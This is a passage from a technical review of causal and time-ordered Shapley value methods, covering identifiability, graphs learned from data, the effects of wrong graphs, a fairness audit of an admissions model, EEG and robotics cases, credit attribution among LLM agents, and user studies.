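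*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* proves that if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any group of them. One check per feature is therefore enough. With 20 features, this means 20 checks instead of as many as a million, and one can run them before training anything.

The proof uses the fact that the ID algorithm fails only when it finds a hedge, a particular pattern of hidden common causes. A hedge that blocks identification for a coalition also blocks it for some single feature. That feature is either in the coalition or can affect the outcome only through members of the coalition.

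The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The graph is correct and includes all the hidden common causes.
- There is one outcome variable.
- Every combination of values has a positive probability.
- Nothing is known about the form of the equations, such as whether they are linear.

The positive-probability assumption fails in some of the earlier examples. A day number fixes the season, and the role "husband" fixes a person's sex.

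The paper also states the converse, that a feature's do-Shapley value is identifiable only if all n checks succeed. This is too strong for individual features. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, with a hidden common cause of X2 and X3, the effect of setting X2 isn't identifiable. But X1 contributes only when it enters first, so its do-Shapley value is a third of v({X1}) − v(∅), and the data determine both terms. A failed check therefore makes some features' do-Shapley values unidentifiable, but not necessarily all.

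### Learning the graph from data

Users who don't know the graph can try to learn it from data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line between any two that are independent given some set of the others. It then looks for two unconnected variables, A and B, that are both joined to a third, C. If the test that separated A from B didn't hold C fixed, C must be a common effect, so both lines become arrows into C. Further rules orient some of the remaining lines, but others may stay undirected because several graphs fit the data equally well.

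A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow by regression in the graphs that remain possible. Ng and colleagues multiply the average strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome and add up the paths to get the feature's total effect, Wᵢ. The credits then take three steps:

1. Compute causal Shapley values, drawing absent features from linear regressions on their parents.
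2. Multiply each feature's value by |Wᵢ| / Σ|Wⱼ|, its share of the total causal strength.
3. Multiply all the results by one common factor, so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

The second step counts causal strength twice, since the values from the first step already depend on it. In the chain example, with an outcome of 2·X2, the causal values of 1 and 5 become about 0.55 and 5.45.

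Reweighting also violates the axioms. Suppose f = X1 + 2·X2, the outcome follows the same equation, and the two features are independent and have mean 0. Then the marginal, conditional and causal values are equal.

| Observed (X1, X2) | Ordinary credit | Causal SHAP credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1.5 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 3, −1 | 3, −2 | −3, 4 |

The first row violates symmetry, because the two features are interchangeable in the game. In the second row, both signs are wrong because the reweighted values, 1 and −4/3, add up to −1/3, so both must be multiplied by −3 to restore the correct total of 1. This factor depends on the prediction, so linearity also fails.

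Ng and colleagues claim to preserve three properties, including consistency, which requires that a feature's credit not fall when a model responds more strongly to it. They prove this for the values before rescaling and say that it clearly carries over to the rescaled values, but it doesn't. If X1 contributed 3.5 instead of 3 in the second row, its credit would fall from −3 to −10.5.

They also redefine "missingness" so that a feature gets a value of 0 if the graph has no path from it to the outcome, even if the model relies heavily on that feature. This makes the method unsuitable for an audit.

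Ng and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated datasets with 1,000 rows each. In one, smoking and stress both cause lung cancer and coffee drinking, but coffee has no effect on cancer. They used ordinary SHAP values for a model without coffee as the correct answer.

| Feature | Reference | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP | Asymmetric | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 | 5.94 | 2.16 |
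| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.91 | 0.26 |
| Coffee | none | 0.00 | 1.95 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

Causal SHAP came closest. Most of the published "root mean square errors" are actually sums of squared errors, but this doesn't affect the ranking. Causal SHAP also had the smallest error on the other dataset, about heart disease, although it gave sleep duration a value of only 2.24, compared with 3.64 in the reference. Both datasets were easy cases for learning a graph because they had no hidden causes and the PC algorithm can orient every arrow in them.

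The real data came from studies of irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. Nobody knows the correct credits for these data, so Ng and colleagues added features to a random forest's input in order of importance and measured how well it predicted using the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it.

| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
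|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.859 | 0.627 |
| Conditional | 0.859 | 0.624 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.855 | 0.626 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.827 | 0.587 |
| Asymmetric | 0.823 | 0.618 |

The scores of the top three methods differ by much less than the standard deviations between runs, which were about 0.013 to 0.028. A method can also do well on this test by finding predictive features early, whether or not they are causes. The results therefore provide little evidence that the learned graph improved the explanations.

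Language models are another possible source of graphs. When Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the two-group graph for the census data, it replied that the graph was unrealistic because it had no arrows among the social and economic features, and proposed the 26 arrows mentioned earlier. The new graph adds detail but drops some constraints, such as the requirement that race come before marital status. The differences between the two sets of credits therefore reflect both changes.

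### What a wrong graph does to the credits

Suppose the true graph is X1 → X2, with the numbers from the chain example and f = X1 + 2·X2, so the total credit to divide between the features is 8. The table shows how the credit for X1 changes with the graph the user supplies.

| Graph supplied | Causal, all orders | Conditional, causes first |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 (correct) | 3 | 4 |
| No arrow | 2 | 2.4 |
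| X2 → X1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Reversing the arrow changes the cause-first credit by 3.2, twice as much as it changes the causal credit. This supports Heskes and colleagues' claim that averaging over all orders makes the values less sensitive to mistakes in the graph. The marginal credit is 2 in every case because it doesn't use the graph.

Few experiments address this question. Some work described earlier is relevant, including the XOR example, the comparison of two census graphs, and the outlier tests with missing arrows. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* leaves sensitivity to the graph for future work. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to mistakes in the graph and lacks the "doubly robust" guarantee of some older estimators, which remain accurate if one of two fitted models is wrong. That guarantee wouldn't protect against a wrong arrow in the graph.

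The most systematic test of errors in the graph comes from *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which uses a model's gradients instead of Shapley values to assign credit along causal paths. The experiment altered 25%, 50% or 75% of a graph's arrows by removing them, reversing them or adding false ones. Removing or reversing arrows made the credits much worse, while adding false ones had little effect. In simulated gene data, removing or reversing arrows did no harm when this affected only "housekeeping" genes, which weren't among the causes the method was meant to find.

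The likely explanation is that a fitted equation can give a false cause an effect close to zero, but it can't use a cause that the graph leaves out. If so, extra arrows should also do fairly little harm to causal Shapley values over all orders, provided there are enough data to estimate the weak effects. Extra arrows are riskier for cause-first values, because even an arrow with no effect changes which orders count. A user who is unsure about an arrow should therefore probably include it for causal values over all orders, but be more cautious when restricting the orders.

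Lee and colleagues point out that the credits shouldn't be completely insensitive to the graph either, since they are supposed to reflect it. A user needs to know whether a conclusion holds under every graph they find plausible. Bucur mentions a study by Banerjee and colleagues of social and economic disparities and COVID-19, which considered three plausible partial graphs. The same approach works when the PC algorithm leaves a line undirected. In the example above, the causal credit of X1 would be either 3 or 1.4, so one could safely report that X1 raised the prediction, but not by how much. Ng and colleagues suggest combining several possible graphs as future work. Here, an average of 2.2 would be less informative than the two separate values, because it would hide how much the credit depends on the direction of a single arrow.

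## Uses in explaining predictions

Most of the examples so far were about finding which features contributed to a prediction or an event, such as a person's income, a day's bike rentals, a patient's survival or a slow website. Some users have a narrower question. An auditor may want to know whether gender affects a decision in ways it shouldn't, and an engineer may want to know which part of a system to fix. The question largely determines how to use the graph, and putting causes first isn't always the right choice.

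### Testing an admissions model for discrimination

A university may admit more men than women because women tend to apply to more competitive departments. On one view of fairness this is acceptable, but any other effect of gender on admission is not. Frye and colleagues test for such an effect by revealing the department before gender. This reverses the causal order, because gender influences the choice of department. Gender then gets credit only for what it adds to the prediction once the department is known.

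They simulated two sets of applicants. In both, half of the applicants are men, and test scores have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Department 1 is the more competitive one, and 80% of women but only 20% of men apply there. The probability of admission is

fair version: σ(score − 2·department + 1)

unfair version: σ(score − 2·department + 2·referral),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Referral is 1 for two thirds of men and one third of women, because men at the university recommend other men more often. The data don't record referrals.

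These equations correct an apparent misprint. The published ones add 2·department, with constants of −1 and −2, which would make department 1 easier to get into. Under the published fair version, 62% of women and 38% of men would get a place, but Frye and colleagues report the reverse. For the unfair version, they report 64% of men and 36% of women. The corrected equation gives about 66% and 34%, so their constants may have been slightly different.

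The overall rates are too similar to reveal which version is unfair, but the rates within each department do so clearly:

| Chance of admission | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, department 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Fair, department 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Unfair, department 0 | 73% | 61% |
| Unfair, department 1 | 39% | 27% |

Frye and colleagues trained a small neural network on each dataset, using gender, department and test score. The networks got 73.6% and 73.2% of test cases right. When the department was revealed first, gender's credit was practically zero for the fair data and clearly positive for the unfair data. Once the department is known, gender doesn't help predict admission in the fair data, but in the unfair data it still helps predict who had a referral, so the network learned to use it.

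Ordinary conditional Shapley values can't make this distinction. In half of the orderings they average over, gender comes before department, and learning that an applicant is a man then raises the expected chance of admission from 50% to 62%, even in the fair version.

Marginal values would probably have worked just as well here, however, because an ideal model of the fair data ignores gender. The two approaches differ when a model uses a stand-in for gender, such as membership of a club that all the men and none of the women belong to. The marginal value of gender is then 0. The test by Frye and colleagues gives gender credit, but only in the orders that place it before the club, which are a third of those they allow. An auditor who wants to measure the whole effect should therefore place gender immediately after the department.

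The test also relies on the department being an acceptable reason for a difference. If staff had steered women towards the competitive department, the data could look the same, gender would still get no credit, and the whole gap of 24 percentage points would count as fair.

The opposite mistake is possible too. Suppose gender and school preparation both affect which department people choose, and preparation also affects admission but isn't in the data. Among applicants to the same department, men and women will tend to differ in preparation. Gender would get credit for the effect of this difference on admission, even if the university treated equally prepared applicants alike.

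### Splitting an effect by path

Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023), in *PWSHAP*, try to measure how much of an attribute's effect passes through each of several other features. Their method is for a binary feature T, such as sex or a medical treatment. For a set S of the other features, they define the effect of T as

Ψ(S) = E[ f | x_S, T = 1 ] − E[ f | x_S, T = 0 ].

In the conditional Shapley value, the marginal contribution of adding T to S is Ψ(S) multiplied by t − P(T = 1 | x_S), where t is the person's own value of T. In the fair admissions data, for example, Ψ(∅) is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, and a man's gender contributes half of that, 0.12, when it is added first.

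The path-wise effect through a feature C is then

Ψ(all other features) − Ψ(all other features except C).

In simulations of college admissions, Ter-Minassian and colleagues varied whether sex affected admission through exam results, department choice, both or neither. The table shows the average size of each effect over 25 datasets, relative to the standard deviation of the outcome.

| What carries the effect of sex | Path through exam | Path through department | Causal Shapley, indirect |
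|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| Department only | 0.059 | 0.715 | 0.091 |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.354 | 0.089 |

The path-wise effects identify which features carry the influence of sex, while the indirect part of the causal Shapley value only suggests that some feature does.

The table leaves out the signs, which are confusing. In the fair version above, changing the gender of an applicant with an average test score has no effect on an ideal model's prediction if we know both the score and the department. If we know only the score, men have a 64% chance and women 36%, a difference of 0.28. The path-wise effect through department is therefore 0 − 0.28 = −0.28, although this path helps men. The sign is negative because the formula measures how the effect of gender changes when we fix the department, and fixing it removes the men's advantage.

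The paper's main example uses the census data and the causal graph of Frye and colleagues. The model gives a white, divorced manager aged 38 a 53% chance of a high income, about 30 percentage points above average. The path-wise effect of race is 0.361 through marital status and 0.077 through capital gains, while the direct and indirect causal Shapley values of race are both below 0.01.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues conclude that marital status is the predominant path. But the 0.361 means that the difference between the predictions for white and non-white people is 0.361 larger when we know the person is divorced. This could happen because race has a stronger effect among divorced people, even if race did not influence who gets divorced. The comparison with causal Shapley values is also a little misleading, because a Shapley value compares a white person with an average over everyone, most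 of whom are white, while the path-wise effect compares white people with non-white people.

Estimation is also difficult because the method divides each contribution by t − P(T = 1 | x_S). If 90% of similar people are white, it divides by 0.1 for a white person, which multiplies any error by ten.

The directions of the arrows affect how the numbers are interpreted but not how they are calculated. Ter-Minassian and colleagues see this as a strength, because experts who disagree about the arrows can interpret the same numbers in their own way. It seems more like a weakness for an auditor, who can't tell from the number whether a feature transmits the effect of race or only shares a cause with race.

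The case for conditional values is stronger in audits. One example used a model built to discriminate only when an applicant's gender and department matched in the usual way, which was true of 99% of applicants. Calculating marginal values involves testing the model on many unusual combinations, so these values made it look fairer than it was. Its conditional values were almost the same as those for a model that always discriminated.

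### How much of a recording a model needs

The features of a recording have a natural order in time. Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second EEG recordings of brain activity, each with 178 measurements. The network classified 98.3% of test cases correctly, compared with 80% for always guessing the more common class.

The measurements were revealed in the order they occurred, so only one order was admissible. The credit fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 measurements, which spanned about a seventh of a second. Ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

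This shows that the network rarely needs more than the first 25 measurements, but it doesn't show that the start of the recording is special. Most seizures last between 30 and 120 seconds, so a recording lies either completely inside or completely outside a seizure, and its starting point is arbitrary. Revealing the measurements backwards would probably have concentrated the credit at the end. Some of the difference between the ordinary and time-ordered values may also come from the value function rather than the order, because the ordinary values used the marginal value function and the time-ordered ones used the conditional one.

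The same values can help decide which features to collect. Along a single order, the credits up to time t add up to the accuracy the model gains from the measurements so far. Accuracy is again measured by drawing each answer at random from the predicted probabilities. For an ideal model, averaging the predictions over the later measurements, given the earlier ones, produces the best possible prediction from the earlier ones alone. The running total should then match the accuracy of a new model that never sees the later measurements.

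Frye and colleagues checked this by training a separate network for every possible cut-off, five times each. The networks' accuracies closely followed the running total of the time-ordered credits. This is one of the few cases in which Shapley values could be compared with an independent measurement, and it supports using cause-first or time-ordered values to select features. The check required 890 networks, while using the credits instead needs only the original network and a second one that fills in missing measurements.

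The result applies to groups of features in the order in which they entered. Low credit alone doesn't justify dropping a feature. A measurement late in the recording has low credit because the earlier ones already contain its information, but it would become useful if they were missing.

### A robot arm and a lever

In engineering, the causal graph often comes from knowing how a machine works. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) explains a neural network that controls a robot arm to move a lever to a target angle. The network receives eight numbers, and its four outputs move three joints and open or close the gripper.

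The researchers arranged the inputs in four groups and assumed that the features within a group influence each other:

1. the lever's target angle
2. the angles of the three joints
3. the gripper's opening, and the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever
4. the lever's current angle

In 15 tests on the real robot, attributions were examined at three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. Causal Shapley values generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and marginal values gave more to the distances. During the pull, the two distances received over half of the total marginal credit for three of the four outputs. This difference is expected because moving a joint changes the distances, and the causal rule gives the joint some of the credit for that change.

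Remman and colleagues argue that the causal values agree better with human intuition, since it is hard to control a joint without knowing its position. They didn't ask any users, and one of their results conflicts with this claim. When the arm grasped the lever, the lever's current angle ranked as the most important input by marginal values but lowest overall by causal values. Remman and colleagues find this curious, because the robot needs the lever's position. They think the causal rule moved some of the lever's credit to the groups before it.

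Like shapr, the researchers' software accepts only a sequence of feature groups, so they had to put the target angle before the joints, although they considered the two unrelated. The target received about the same credit under both rules, which reassured them.

Whether the target is unrelated to the joint angles depends on the time scale. At any one moment, changing the target doesn't move the arm. But the network has been moving the arm towards that target for several steps, so the target has already influenced the joint angles. The current lever angle has influenced them in the same way. A graph of a controlled system therefore needs separate variables for different times, or it leaves out the controller's effects.

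Other applied work is mostly about health. It includes the cancer study described earlier and a 2025 study by Su and colleagues, listed by Bucur, that used causal Shapley values to deal with confounding in predictions of death among hemodialysis patients.

### Teams of agents and written instructions

Developers of systems built from language models often know the graph without inferring it from data, because they decide which component receives which output. The components are then the players in the Shapley value calculation.

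In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied seven language-model agents that trade stocks. Three analysts summarise news, prices and company accounts. Three others use these summaries to write an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral outlook. A trader reads the outlooks and makes the trading decision. A coalition's value is the Sharpe ratio of its trades, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns.

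The credits are ordinary Shapley values. The method uses the graph to reduce computation by skipping coalitions that can't function and reusing outputs that several coalitions share. Xia and colleagues report that it makes over 80% fewer calls to the language model and produces similar credits.

A rough count shows where such a saving could come from. Running every member of all 128 coalitions takes 448 calls. Suppose a coalition can trade only if it contains the trader and at least one agent from each of the other two layers, which leaves 49 coalitions. Each of the three analysts then needs one call, each of the three outlook agents needs seven (one for each possible group of analysts), and the trader needs 49, for a total of 73 calls, or 84% fewer.

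The system then rewrites the instructions of the agent with the lowest credit, if that credit is below a threshold. This seems risky because the trader's instructions could be the worst of all and the system would still rewrite another agent's. No coalition can trade without the trader, so if extra agents never reduce performance, the trader always gets at least as much credit as anyone else. *SkillShapley* (2026), which values the steps of an agent's written instructions, similarly warns that a large Shapley value may only show that a step was necessary, since removing one step from a workflow like an assembly line can stop the whole process.

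*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the graph to restrict the orders. A "skill" is a document that tells an agent how to do a type of task, and the players are its rules, examples and scripts. If a rule refers to a script, the script must enter first. Parts of the same section must also enter together, so that the agent doesn't work with fragments of several sections. This is a random-order value like those of Frye and colleagues, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling method doesn't give all the permitted orders equal weight.

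One application calculates the credit for each part of a document in two ways, by deleting the missing parts or by replacing them with neutral text of the same length. The difference between the two credits shows how much a part's added length reduces its credit. A part with useful content but a large reduction is a candidate for shortening.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because the agent has to attempt real tasks for every coalition. With 50 parts, 40 tasks and ten orders, it would take 40,800 attempts. Li and colleagues use only eight tasks per order, the same eight for every coalition in that order, and stop once the score is close to that of the full document. By their formula, this reduces the number of attempts to about 1,900.

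As with cause-first values, a part that is useful only in combination with later parts gets little credit. A script that does nothing until a rule refers to it may have a value of zero. Anyone shortening a document based on these values therefore needs to keep everything the remaining parts depend on.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records a graph of which pieces of text led to which others during a single run, and derives the value function from that graph. This takes much less computation than repeated runs, but it relies on a language model's estimate of what would have happened without a given agent.

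### Do people make better decisions?

No published study seems to have tested whether people judge or act better when they see Shapley values that take a causal graph into account. The closest experiments either show people the graph itself or compare Shapley values that don't use one.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what a trained agent would do next. Each answered one set of questions with a causal graph of the current situation and another with SHAP values. They got 8 out of 8 right with the graph and 4 out of 8 with SHAP. If these were 16 independent answers, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory.

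The graph was also a different kind of explanation. Its signed and weighted arrows connected numbers of units, with one showing, for example, that more barracks lead to more soldiers. It may have helped simply because the questions were about what would happen next. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) makes a similar comparison with non-expert users, who try to reach a desired outcome using either an interactive causal graph or SHAP. Neither design can show what a graph adds to a Shapley value.

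A much larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for caution about Shapley values in general. In it, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with one of eight kinds of Shapley value or with no explanation. The researchers left out causal values because these need assumptions and models of the data that often don't suit fast commercial systems. Across 3,735 reviews, no kind reliably made decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident. With conditional values, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those with no explanation, while the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times.

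Cause-first values use the same conditional value function, so they could well have the same effect. People may also find a causal explanation more convincing than a list of correlations. One of the game players in Zhang and colleagues' study said the directed links made them feel more confident than SHAP did, but the fraud study shows that confidence can rise without any improvement in decisions.

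The fraud study also casts some doubt on an argument for time-ordered values. Frye and colleagues see it as an advantage that their EEG explanation concentrates credit on a few features. But Oliveira e Silva and colleagues saw no sign that analysts found such explanations clearer, and the explanations were associated with lower confidence.
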